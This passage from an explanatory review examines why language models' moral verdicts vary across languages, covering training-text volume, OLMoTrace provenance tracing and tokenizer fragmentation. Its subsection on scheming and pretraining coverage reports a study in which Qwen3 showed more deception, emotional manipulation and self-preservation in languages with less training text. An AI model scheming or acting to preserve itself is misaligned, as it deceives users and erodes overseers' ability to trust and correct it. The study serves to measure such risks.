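The verdicts didn't follow the same pattern as the scores. In every language, all three models tended to say that the fictional rich country Auroria should share its innovations with a poor neighbor, but ChatGPT's reasoning on that dilemma got a P-score of 56.5 in English and 30.0 in Hindi. GPT-4's average P-score was nearly the same in Russian as in English, yet its verdicts differed from the English ones more in Russian than in any other language. Farid and colleagues likewise found that models' reasoning was more alike across languages than their verdicts were.

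It makes sense that the amount of training text would affect the quality of reasoning more than the direction of verdicts. To rank 12 considerations, a model has to understand and compare all of them, and misreading any one can spoil the ranking. To give a verdict, it may need only the gist, plus whatever general leaning it has learned in other languages. Even when it misses the gist, its errors won't necessarily all favor the same verdict.

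Suppose a model condemns the conduct in 80 of 100 dilemmas in English. In a language it knows poorly, it misreads 32 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20, and condemns a random half of each group. Then 16 verdicts flip from condemning to excusing and 4 flip the other way, so it condemns 68 of the 100. The flip rate is 20%, but the model still condemns most of the conduct. Misreading of this kind moves the share it condemns towards 50%, but can't make it mostly excuse what it mostly condemns in English. A default answer or a real difference in norms could do that.

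Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that models learn a society's values from its text when there is enough of it. They note that Russia is far from the English-speaking countries on a map of values from the World Values Survey. The results fit this explanation only partly, because China is close to Russia on that map, yet the models' verdicts in Chinese and Russian differed significantly, and ChatGPT's Russian verdicts were quite similar to its English ones.

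*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) gives some support to the split between quality and direction. Researchers trained models on material that promotes compassion for animals, then trained one further on coding data and another on general helpfulness data. All of this training was in English. The model trained on coding data kept more of the compassion in every language tested, although both models scored lower in Hindi than in English. The value therefore carried over even where the quality of the text dropped. On a broader test of moral reasoning, however, the order reversed in Hindi, which the paper attributes mainly to differences in whether the models answered in the language of the request.

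### Newer models and the size of the gap

GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 are several generations old, so their scores don't describe current assistants. MultiTP's models also date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated it in many languages with current models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 75 model configurations on the Moral Machine and found that larger models agreed better with human preferences. MultiTP found the opposite within the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 families, which is a reason to be careful with any conclusion that depends on one way of scoring agreement.

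Zhou and colleagues avoided part of that difficulty by leaving out morally ambiguous scenarios, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a mistake than a different moral view. The correct answers still came from English datasets rather than labels by native speakers. On single-sentence cases, Llama 3 8B was right 88.3% of the time in English, 65.2% in Vietnamese and 63.0% in Indonesian. GPT-4 was right 96.5% of the time in English, 86.7% in Vietnamese and 90.3% in Indonesian. The gap between English and the other two languages was much smaller for GPT-4, the stronger model, as the too-little-text hypothesis predicts.

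For still newer models, the gap may be too small to detect with easy questions. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (Basu, Kolari and Yu, 2025) tested five models on 100 moral questions, such as whether you should always tell the truth, in six languages including Hindi and Swahili. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both averaged 4.99 out of 5. The only possible grades were 1, 3 and 5, so each must have received the top grade on all but about three of its 600 answers. The weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, averaged 4.49.

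Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned these grades by reading an English translation of each answer and judging how well the model justified it. A "yes" in Hindi and a "no" in English could both get a 5. So the study suggests that strong models can now give a competent short answer to a simple moral question in Swahili, but it doesn't show whether they give the same answer in English.

### Scheming and pretraining coverage

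Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) link the amount of training text in a language to a model's conduct rather than its moral verdicts. In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, they studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own objectives while appearing to be aligned. An automated auditor, itself a language model, drew Qwen3-30B-A3B into long conversations in six languages. A second model then scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 for five behaviors, including deception and emotional manipulation. The average was about 2.1 in English and Chinese, 2.6 in Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese, and 3.2 in Vietnamese. Scores in the four languages with less training text averaged 34.2% higher than in English and Chinese, which the paper reports as a statistically significant difference.

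Much of the gap comes from one behavior, self-preservation, which scored the minimum of 1.0 in English, Chinese and Arabic but 4.4 in Vietnamese. Without it, the gap would be about 18%. Truong and colleagues also had to estimate coverage, because the maker of Qwen3 doesn't publish language shares. They could only divide the languages into two groups, so Spanish counts as a language with less text, along with Vietnamese.

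They caution that translation may have changed the tone of the instructions and that the single judge model may have scored some languages more harshly than others. They also suggest that safety training is concentrated in English and Chinese and carries over less well to languages with less pretraining text. If so, the effects of having little pretraining text and little alignment data would combine.

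## Tracing moral answers to training text in OLMo 2

The content hypothesis, the other hypothesis about training text, is that a model's moral answers in a language resemble those of the language's speakers because the text reflects their morals. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, call this the intuitive view and give several reasons it might fail. Developers choose which text to keep, some of the text in a language is translated from another, and some cultures have put far less of their writing online.

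Evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that a model's verdicts in a language match those of the language's speakers, and that the model learned them from text in that language. In the current version of *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid and colleagues looked for evidence of both by comparing models' verdicts with those of native speakers and searching one model's training data for phrases from its answers.

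The first version, from September 2025, tested seven models on two English datasets machine-translated into five other languages, and had no native labels. It reported that the models' reasoning stressed duty in South Asian languages and outcomes in Western ones. The current version covers 13 models and finds their reasoning much more alike across languages than the first version did.

### Agreement with speakers

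The 13 open-weight models have between 2 and 70 billion parameters and come from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Farid and colleagues prompted them in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In each prompt, they told the model to think step by step and to return its reasoning and a numerical verdict in JSON, a strict format that a program can read.

The human verdicts came from four datasets. MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 stories about breaking rules, and ETHICS, a much larger collection of short cases, have English labels. CMoralEval has Chinese scenarios and labels. UniMoral has labels from speakers of all six languages, and Farid and colleagues used 194 of its dilemmas.

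Published CMoralEval scores, which measure how well models match Chinese moral labels, average 0.46 in Chinese and 0.52 in English. If models absorbed each language's morals, the Chinese score should be higher. But these scores are weak evidence of whose morals the models learned, because each item has only two possible verdicts, and guessing would score about 0.5 if right and wrong actions were equally common.

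UniMoral gives a more useful comparison. Average agreement with its native labels fell from 0.75 in English to 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Farid and colleagues describe UniMoral's scenarios as native to each language and argue that the gaps can't come from translation. However, Kumar and Jurgens (2025), who introduced UniMoral in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, had Llama models write the scenarios in English, some modeled on dilemmas from psychology and some on Reddit posts. They then machine-translated the scenarios into the other five languages and checked the results by hand. Only the labels are native, so translation could still explain part of the gaps.

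The labels also limit how high any model can score, because each label is the majority choice of only three people. Suppose 70% of Hindi speakers prefer one of the two actions in every dilemma. A majority of three randomly chosen speakers will pick that action 78% of the time, so even a model that always picked the more popular action would match only 78% of the labels. The English average of 0.75 may therefore be close to the best possible score. The Hindi average is far too low for this limit to explain it.

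### Failed answers in the Hindi scores

A Hindi average of 0.32 could mean that models have different morals from Hindi speakers, that they understand Hindi poorly, or that they often fail to give a usable verdict. The appendix to *One Model, Many Morals* gives scores for each model, and these point to failed answers. This selection shows the pattern:

| Model | Native labels, English | Native labels, Arabic | Native labels, Hindi | ETHICS justice, Hindi | ETHICS duties, Hindi |
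|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

On the native Hindi labels, two Llama models scored 0.79 and 0.70, and the other eleven models scored between 0.13 and 0.35. Weak Hindi can't easily explain this split, because Qwen3.5 27B scored 0.93 on Hindi cases about justice and 0.13 on Hindi cases about duties. A model that can judge a claim about fairness in Hindi should know enough Hindi to judge whether an excuse is reasonable.

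Different morals don't explain the score of 0.13 either. Guessing at random between the two actions would score about 0.5. To score 0.13 through sincere disagreement, a model would have to reject the speakers' choice in nearly nine out of ten dilemmas, yet agree with English speakers most of the time. A model could also score 0.13 by always giving the same answer, but only if the speakers had chosen that answer in about 29% of the dilemmas, and Kumar and Jurgens found that choices split almost evenly between the two actions.

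The most likely explanation is that the scoring program found no readable verdict in many Hindi replies, or misread them. Farid and colleagues print an example with verdicts in five languages but none in Hindi. The first version of their paper also reported that refusals and formatting errors were far more common in languages such as Hindi and Urdu. If the current scores count unreadable replies as errors, a low score mostly reflects formatting problems. If they exclude those replies, as the first version did, the score may depend on a small number of dilemmas.

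The Hindi average is therefore weaker evidence of poor competence than it looks, and no evidence of a distinct Hindi morality. Some of the low Arabic scores probably have the same cause. The smallest version of Gemma 4 scored 0.67 in Arabic and the largest scored 0.13, although the larger model should understand Arabic at least as well.

The two Llama models agreed with Hindi speakers about as well as with English speakers, as the content hypothesis predicts. But a model with a single set of values would also agree equally well with both groups if they mostly chose the same action. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to score only the dilemmas on which the two groups disagreed. Even then, two models from one family, chosen after their scores were known, wouldn't be conclusive evidence.

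### Do speakers' values predict the verdicts?

UniMoral's annotators also filled in a questionnaire on their moral values. Farid and colleagues used it to score each annotator on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each language, they ran a regression to estimate how well each score predicted the models' choice of action, with the other four scores held constant.

Care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. Fairness predicted them in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions. Authority and purity predicted them in Russian, also in opposite directions. No concern predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Four of the 30 possible links were significant, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold.

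Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't adapt to the values of each community, but their design could hardly have shown that models do adapt. The questionnaire scores describe annotators, not dilemmas, and the models never saw who had labeled which dilemma. If dilemmas were assigned more or less at random, the annotators who cared most about preventing harm were no more likely to get one dilemma than another. The models' choices would then be unrelated to the annotators' scores even if the models reproduced the typical verdict of Hindi speakers perfectly.

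The first version reported the opposite for care, finding that it consistently influenced verdicts across languages. In that version, a program trained on UniMoral's English data inferred the values behind each verdict, so it may have carried English associations into the other languages. Neither regression is good evidence for or against the content hypothesis.

In an analysis of wording by Farid and colleagues, words related to care in a dilemma were associated with more permissive verdicts in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but not in Hindi or Spanish. The analysis used machine translations of an English dictionary of morally loaded words. When the researchers translated the Arabic version back into English, its average similarity to the original was only 0.68 on a scale where 1 is identical, so some of the differences between languages may come from the dictionary.

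### How OLMoTrace works

It is hard to study whether a model draws on Hindi text when it answers in Hindi, because most developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of that data for exact matches with a model's reply. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through post-training.

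The search relies on an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase, the program finds where it would stand in the list, and the entries on either side show how much of it occurs in the data. OLMoTrace then works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the reply that occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, start or end in the middle of a word, or sit inside a longer match.
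2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. For this it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ), and prefers the lowest products. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. For each remaining stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many telling words they share with the whole prompt and reply.

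The second step favors rare words as well as length. Suppose a reply contains a common phrase of four tokens, each of which makes up 1% of the training text, and a rarer phrase of three tokens, each of which makes up 0.01%. Multiplying the token frequencies gives 10⁻⁸ for the first phrase and 10⁻¹² for the second. OLMoTrace ranks the shorter phrase higher because its product is lower. In a typical reply of about 450 tokens, it keeps only 23 stretches.

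### What the traces found

Farid and colleagues traced 26,382 English replies from OLMo 2 32B to its training data, along with 6,072 Chinese replies to CMoralEval and 970 replies to UniMoral in its five non-English languages. About 3.1% of the tokens in the English replies matched that data word for word. On UniMoral, the figure ranged from about 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. The researchers conclude that the model abstracts its moral judgments from many texts rather than copying them.

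That may be true, but the 3.1% figure doesn't establish it. OLMoTrace had already discarded most matches in its second step, so the figure isn't the share of the reply that occurs somewhere in the training data. Farid and colleagues also call it "span density", and if it counts spans rather than tokens, the share of matching text would be several times higher.

They also point out that 86% of the matched text was in the model's step-by-step thinking and only about 1% in the verdict, but the verdict is a single number and could hardly contain more. A better argument against copying is that correct and incorrect replies matched the training data to the same extent.

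DCLM, a large collection of web pages, supplied over 90% of the documents retrieved for English replies. It supplied 72–78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% for Chinese, and only 18% for Russian. StarCoder, a collection of computer code, also supplied many of the matches for Chinese. The Russian replies had more matches in the later stages of training.

Farid and colleagues suggest that text in some languages may make up a larger share of those later stages. They also note that post-training data contain many step-by-step explanations, which would match the style of a moral argument whatever its content. The English figures support the point about style, since post-training text makes up about 0.03% of OLMo 2's data but supplied 2.8% of the matches, roughly 80 times its share.

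The matched pages were mostly in the language of the reply. Among pages with a web address, 97% of the matches for English replies were in English, 89% of those for Chinese replies were in Chinese and 85% of those for Spanish replies were in Spanish. The shares for Arabic, Hindi and Russian were higher still. Exact matching almost guarantees this result, since a Hindi phrase can only match a page that contains it, so the result gives little support to the content hypothesis. A model that processed the dilemma in English-like terms internally and put the answer into Hindi at the end would produce the same result.

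The origin of the pages is more informative. For English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian, most pages came from the corresponding part of the world, while many of the Arabic and Spanish matches came from pages of unclear origin. But among the pages that turned up most often, eight of the top ten for Arabic replies and nine of the top ten for Hindi replies were mainly in English. Farid and colleagues write that pages in the reply's own language dominate the Russian and Spanish lists, but their table shows only four Russian pages in the Russian list and one wholly Spanish page in the Spanish list.

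Many of these pages have little to do with morality. Frequent matches for Chinese replies included an article on a restaurant's architecture, commentary on video-game design and several pages from essay-writing services. One of the top pages for Spanish was a dictionary entry for "whip". The English list does include a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management and a debate about utilitarianism.

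### Why a matching phrase isn't a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of a reply. A phrase like "we must consider the consequences" may occur on thousands of pages, and the model would probably have learned it without any one of them. Some matches only repeat wording from the prompt or fixed expressions such as "Step 1". A phrase that appears in both OLMo 2's reply and a pastor's blog about abortion therefore doesn't show that the blog affected the model's verdict.

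Training text can also shape a verdict without matching the model's wording. Hindi writers might express a norm about caring for parents in many ways, and the model might learn the norm and state it in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that even small changes in wording can make OLMoTrace less effective. When variables in computer code were renamed, OLMoTrace did well on stretches of 7 tokens but became much worse than a rival method at finding the source of stretches longer than 15 tokens. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared. Rewording a moral argument should have a similar effect.

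Influence functions estimate how much a training example affected a given answer. They use the model's gradients, which show how its internal numbers would change in response to an example, but according to Liu and colleagues, this takes too much computing power for trillions of tokens. The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in their Hindi text, with one using text originally written in Hindi and the other using translations from English, and compare their verdicts in Hindi.

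OLMo 2 is also an awkward model for this question because it learned mainly from English. Farid and colleagues chose it for its open data and as an English-dominant comparison. The content hypothesis is about what a model learns from plenty of Hindi writing, which OLMo 2 never had. Even if OLMo 2 doesn't follow Hindi speakers, Qwen or Gemma might. OLMo 2 scored 0.13 in Hindi and 0.17 in Arabic on the native labels, so the traces in those languages mostly show where the wording of failed or mistaken answers occurs in the training text.

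Farid and colleagues conclude that similar moral reasoning can arise from different training text in each language, based on findings from two models. The evidence for similar reasoning comes largely from explanations written by Qwen3.5 27B, which another model sorted by their steps and ethical frameworks. The training text they traced was OLMo 2's. Nobody can look up which training text Qwen's reasoning matched, and the researchers didn't report the same analysis of reasoning for OLMo 2.

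### An older comparison with single-language models

Another way to check the hypothesis is to compare a multilingual model with one trained only on German text. If the multilingual model keeps each language's morals separate, its judgments in German should resemble the German-only model's more than its own judgments in English. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, using XLM-R, an older multilingual model that represents text as numbers but doesn't hold conversations.

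They inserted verbs with good or bad associations into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and looked for the direction along which the model's representations of these questions differed most. A sentence's position along that direction is its moral score, with −1 as very bad and 1 as very good. They then correlated the scores between models and between languages:

| Language | XLM-R and the single-language model | English and this language, single-language models | English and this language, within XLM-R |
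|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Arabic | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Czech | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

German and Chinese were closer to English within XLM-R than in the separate models, which may mean that English influenced them. Arabic was equally close in both comparisons, and Czech was slightly further from English in XLM-R. XLM-R was trained on much less Arabic and Czech text than the single-language models were, so it may have learned these two languages less well. All the correlations are high, probably because the phrases were simple and people everywhere judge them alike. The single-language models weren't free of English influence either, since Hämmerl and colleagues had tuned all of them on the same English dataset or translations of it.

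Some of XLM-R's differences between languages were plain errors. It gave *Ich erwürg dich!* ("I'll strangle you!") a score of 0.90 in German and −0.62 in English. It also rated *Pures Gift* ("pure poison") as good, perhaps because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present. A researcher who counted only the differences could have mistaken these errors for German moral views.

On a questionnaire about moral values, neither XLM-R nor the single-language models matched the average answers of people in the corresponding countries. People's answers also seemed to vary more within Germany, the United States and the Czech Republic than between them. This is a problem for the content hypothesis because a language's text may contain several competing moralities. A model trained on all of it could learn any of them, or some average that few speakers hold.

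### Comparing answers with values surveys

Vicario and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's answers with representative data on many more populations. They used 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask people to rate how justifiable an act is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The acts included taking a bribe, divorce, abortion and political violence. They asked the model each question ten times in every survey language and averaged the answers. They used the surveys' own translations, which reduces the risk of mistranslation, although ChatGPT translated the added instructions.

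GPT-4o mini's answers varied with the language, but they came closest to the survey answers in English-speaking and Western European countries. The differences between Western countries and the rest were smaller in the model's answers than among people. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered around levels of acceptance typical of the West. Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of this shift. In one passage, they describe the model as stricter than people outside the West on these subjects, but Western populations are more accepting of them, so a shift towards Western levels should usually make the model more lenient.

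GPT-4o mini condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost equally in every language, and more harshly than people do. This uniformity might come from post-training, but the study had no base model for comparison. On political violence, the model's answers varied more between languages than people's did between countries. People nearly everywhere rated it as hard to justify, so differences in speakers' beliefs probably don't explain that variation.

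Part of the match with Western countries may come from how Vicario and colleagues calculated each country's score, which was to weight the model's answers by the languages in which people took the survey. In Kenya, 86% of the questionnaires were in English, so the model's score for Kenya is mostly its English answer and will be close to its score for Britain, whatever the model learned from Swahili text. Egypt, Iraq and Morocco all get the same Arabic answer, however much their populations disagree.

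GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and newer models may respond more to the language of the prompt. In the March 2026 test, Arabic prompts produced lower scores for subjects such as abortion, which fits the content hypothesis better. Both findings can be true if Arabic text moves a model part of the way towards the views of Arabic speakers but leaves it closer to Western ones.

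## Changing how the text is cut into tokens

Hindi and Arabic differ from English in the amount and content of their training text, and tokenizers also split them into smaller pieces. Researchers can change this split when they run a trained model, without changing the text itself, so fragmentation is the easiest of the four proposed causes to test by experiment. They have run such experiments on facts, math and reading, but apparently not on moral dilemmas.

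### How a tokenizer is built

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). The developer starts with a sample of text broken into bytes, the units in which computers store characters. A program counts how often each pair of neighboring pieces occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. In a mostly English sample, it might join "t" and "h" early on, then "th" and "e". The program stops when the vocabulary reaches a preset size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order, so a given text always produces the same tokens.

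Languages share a limited number of places in this vocabulary. If the sample contains 1,000 times as much English as Odia, a language of eastern India, a pair that makes up one in a thousand Odia pairs appears only as often as a pair that makes up one in a million English pairs. The program will therefore build tokens for fairly obscure English words before it finishes those for common Odia words.

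Text in non-Latin scripts also starts out in more pieces. An English letter takes one byte, while a Chinese character or a character in Hindi's Devanagari script takes three. The Hindi word माँ ("mother") has three characters, so it takes nine bytes. If the program hasn't learned to join any of these bytes, the model receives nine tokens, none of which means anything alone.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers covering 97 languages, with the same amount of text for each language. Even at the same vocabulary size, the number of tokens needed for the same content varied widely across languages. One reason is that most tokenizers never join pieces across a space, so a language that uses more spaces to express the same content tends to need more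 tokens. Allowing joins across spaces reduced the differences, as did choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language.

### Measuring fragmentation

As a formula, fragmentation is a ratio of token counts for the same content:

fragmentation of language L = tokens in L / tokens in English

If the story about the paternity test takes 500 tokens in English and 2,100 in Hindi, the fragmentation of Hindi is 4.2. Some researchers count tokens per word instead, but a word can hold much more meaning in one language than in another. Arnett and colleagues mention a single word in Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus".

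*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, April 2026) measured fragmentation in 111 languages with the tokenizer of Qwen3, a widely used open model. Hindi needed over four times as many tokens as English, and Odia needed about ten times as many, although the Odia text had a similar number of characters to the English. At that rate, the 500-token story would take about 5,000 tokens in Odia.

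A language's script predicted its fragmentation better than the amount of available text did. Mehta and colleagues class Hindi as high-resource, yet it was far more fragmented than many Latin-alphabet languages with less text. This helps separate two of the proposed causes. If fragmentation matters more than the amount of text, answers in Hindi should differ from English ones more than answers in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet. The moral reasoning scores that Khandelwal and colleagues reported fit this prediction, but two languages are too few to establish a pattern.

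### How smaller pieces could change a verdict

The tokenizer might split a morally important word into pieces that don't reflect its meaning. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small model's tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness". If a tokenizer split "unfaithful" in a similar way and the model didn't recover the word's meaning, the model would miss an accusation that could decide its moral judgment.

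Pawar and colleagues tested four models on seven kinds of English task. In 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task, their best measure showed that words were split significantly worse in the questions the model got wrong than in those it got right. Rare words are harder to understand and more likely to be split, so rarity rather than tokenization may explain some of this link. Pawar and colleagues call tokenization a weak cause among many.

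Models are also fairly good at reassembling words. Mehta and colleagues traced how this happens across a model's layers. In one example, the tokenizer split the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The researchers could recover "Lay" from the model's internal state after the first layer and the whole name after the fifth.

Fragmentation also uses up context, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Llama 2 couldn't process the Hindi version of Khandelwal and colleagues' test for this reason. Current models can process far more than one story at once, so context should matter mainly for long conversations or prompts with many examples. A limit on the length of the reply could still cut off a verdict that comes after a long explanation.

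Third, the model may learn fragmented words less well. Developers usually set a training budget in tokens, and the same number of tokens can cover very different amounts of text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that 100 billion tokens covered about 471 gigabytes of text with one common tokenizer but only 100 gigabytes with one that treated each byte as a token. Similarly, a billion tokens of Hindi might contain only a quarter as much writing as a billion tokens of English, which would worsen the shortage of training text.

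If a model misreads different words in different dilemmas, its verdicts should flip in both directions, as they do with other comprehension errors. A consistent shift needs a more specific cause. If the model always read the Hindi word for betrayal as milder than it is, it would be more lenient about betrayal in particular. Poor representations of most Hindi words could affect verdicts more broadly by pushing the model towards a default answer. Losing part of the context would shift verdicts consistently only if that part usually favored one side, for example if narrators tended to put their excuses at the end.

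### The same text in different tokens

A tokenizer's vocabulary contains short pieces as well as long ones, so the same text can be cut in many ways. The word "cat" could be one token, or "c" and "at", or three separate letters. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, used this to test models in 27 languages. They define the valid cuts of a text x as

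T(x) = { t : decode(t) = x }

where t is a sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary and decode(t) is the text they spell out. A model that depended only on the text would give much the same output for every sequence in T(x).

Ghosh and Jyothi drew random sequences from this set five times and averaged the results. They also tried cutting the text into single characters. The six tasks covered math, science, general knowledge, reading and everyday situations. These are the average relative drops from each model's score with normal tokens:

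| Model | Average normal score | Drop with random cuts | Drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

A drop of 23.7% lowers a score of 64 to about 49. Zheng and colleagues found that the same Llama model lost only 12.3% of its performance when English text was cut into tokens at random, though they used a different set of tasks.

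This intervention changes only the tokens and keeps the language, wording and model the same. The drop can't come from a bad translation or from different norms in the training text, which means segmentation alone can affect how well a model answers.

Ghosh and Jyothi also report that more fragmented languages were more sensitive to recutting, but their evidence for this is weaker. They used a regression to test whether the number of tokens per word in a science question predicted whether a model would still answer it correctly after recutting. Each extra token per word reduced the odds of a correct answer by about two-thirds in English, by a similar amount in Chinese, and by only about 13% in Italian and Basque. These figures compare questions within each language, not languages with each other, and cover only four languages. On a separate test of matching sentences with their translations,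 high-resource European languages were among those that lost the most accuracy.

The main results also leave out several of the languages that Qwen's tokenizer fragments most, such as Bengali and Gujarati. The tokenizer already splits text in these languages into nearly single characters, so there are few other ways to cut it. A Gujarati sentence can typically be cut in about 13 valid ways with Qwen's tokenizer, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's. Recutting lowered Bengali science scores less in Qwen (from 57.7 to 52.6) than in Gemma (from 65.6 to 53.8), even though Qwen fragments Bengali more.

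Random cuts pose a bigger problem for explaining moral answers because the pieces are unfamiliar as well as small. A model processes ordinary Hindi in the same small pieces it was trained on, but it has rarely or never processed "cat" as "c" and "at". Zheng and colleagues found that a Llama model could repeat recut words correctly 92% of the time but could barely distinguish them from real misspellings. A model may therefore process a recut story as if it were full of typos.

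Ghosh and Jyothi tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of the choice of pieces by limiting how much longer than normal the cuts could be. With a 5% limit, Qwen's science scores fell by about 4% on average, compared with 8.5% with no limit. The English score went from 88.0 to 87.9, while the Hindi score fell from 66.9 to 62.5. Longer sequences therefore can't explain the whole loss. But cuts of near-normal length also change fewer tokens, so the smaller drop doesn't show how much damage comes from length and how much from unfamiliar pieces.

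Splitting text into small pieces may do little harm to a model that has trained on them from the start. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. The model that read single bytes handled typos and similar changes better than models with standard tokenizers, although this doesn't show that it can follow a complicated story.

A larger model seems to help too. On reading questions, the loss from random cuts was 14.6% in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% in one with 14 billion. If this trend continues, the effect should be smaller still in the largest assistants.

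None of these tasks can show whether changing the tokenization changes a model's moral verdicts. They have correct answers, so a lower score means more mistakes. A model could make more mistakes in math and still condemn the same conduct, or give different verdicts on many close cases while its math scores stayed the same. Even if its moral verdicts became less reliable, the drop in math scores wouldn't predict whether they became harsher or more lenient.

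### One language in two alphabets

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so switching alphabets changes the tokens without making them unfamiliar. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) gave Gemma 3 models the same sentences in both alphabets. The two versions share no tokens.

Karne compared the models' internal states using sparse autoencoders, tools that break each state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. It averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in the two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences. Paraphrases within one alphabet or language scored about 0.54, so replacing every token changed the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. The overlap between alphabets rose from 0.50 in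 the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

This is evidence that a model can understand a text the same way even when the tokens differ. However, Karne used only 30 sets of sentences and kept the token counts similar in the two alphabets. The experiment therefore tested the effect of different tokens, but not the effect of splitting text into many more tokens, as happens with Hindi and Odia.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found a larger difference between the alphabets. In a late layer of Gemma-3-12B, features missed the content they were supposed to detect 27.9% of the time in Latin script and 37.3% in Cyrillic. In a much earlier layer, the rates were almost equal, at 22.6% and 23.8%. If the model had trouble assembling Cyrillic words, the gap should already be clear in the earlier layer, so a different cause seems more likely. Miss rates also varied with the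 estimated amount of training text, which could explain the gap even if tokenization had no effect.

### The missing moral test

Nobody seems to have published a study that changes the tokens of a moral dilemma and records the verdict. Li and colleagues and Farid and colleagues changed the language, which alters the words along with the tokens. The missing experiment would need only an open model and a set of dilemmas. One sentence about the paternity test might look like this in two segmentations:

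| Version | Tokens (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Normal | The / parents / refuse / to / help / unless / she / takes / a / patern / ity / test / . |
| Recut | The / par / ents / ref / use / to / he / lp / un / less / she / t / akes / a / pat / ern / ity / te / st / . |

The text is identical, but the second version has 20 tokens instead of 13. Researchers would give both versions to the same model, then repeat the comparison with several hundred dilemmas and with finer cuts, up to about four times the normal number of tokens to match Hindi. They should recut only the story, because recutting the instructions and answer options as well, as Ghosh and Jyothi did, could change how a model answers without changing its judgment. Another version with real typos, cut into tokens the normal way, would show whether the model was just reacting to what looked like careless writing.

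To show that recutting the text matters, the flip rate would have to exceed the model's ordinary inconsistency. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of unedited English dilemmas, and that small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. A flip rate of 8% after recutting would mean little, while 25% would be hard to dismiss. Most of the extra flips would probably come from close cases, where the study found the most instability.

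The researchers could measure direction with a method from Huang and colleagues, who ask about each story with opposite words, such as "Was this wrong?" and "Was this right?". Suppose the replies condemn the conduct 70% of the time after the first question and 90% after the second. The average, 80%, estimates the judgment, and half the difference, 10 points, measures a habit of answering "no". If recutting changed only that habit, researchers who asked just one of the questions would mistake the change for a moral shift.

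If the model condemned the conduct in 60% of dilemmas in English and 50% in Hindi, and recutting the English text lowered its rate to 52%, fragmentation could explain much of the gap between the languages. It would explain less if part of the drop came from the pieces being unfamiliar to the model. If the English rate stayed at 60% and few extra verdicts flipped, fragmentation would look like a poor explanation, though a model that easily reassembles English words might still struggle with Hindi ones.

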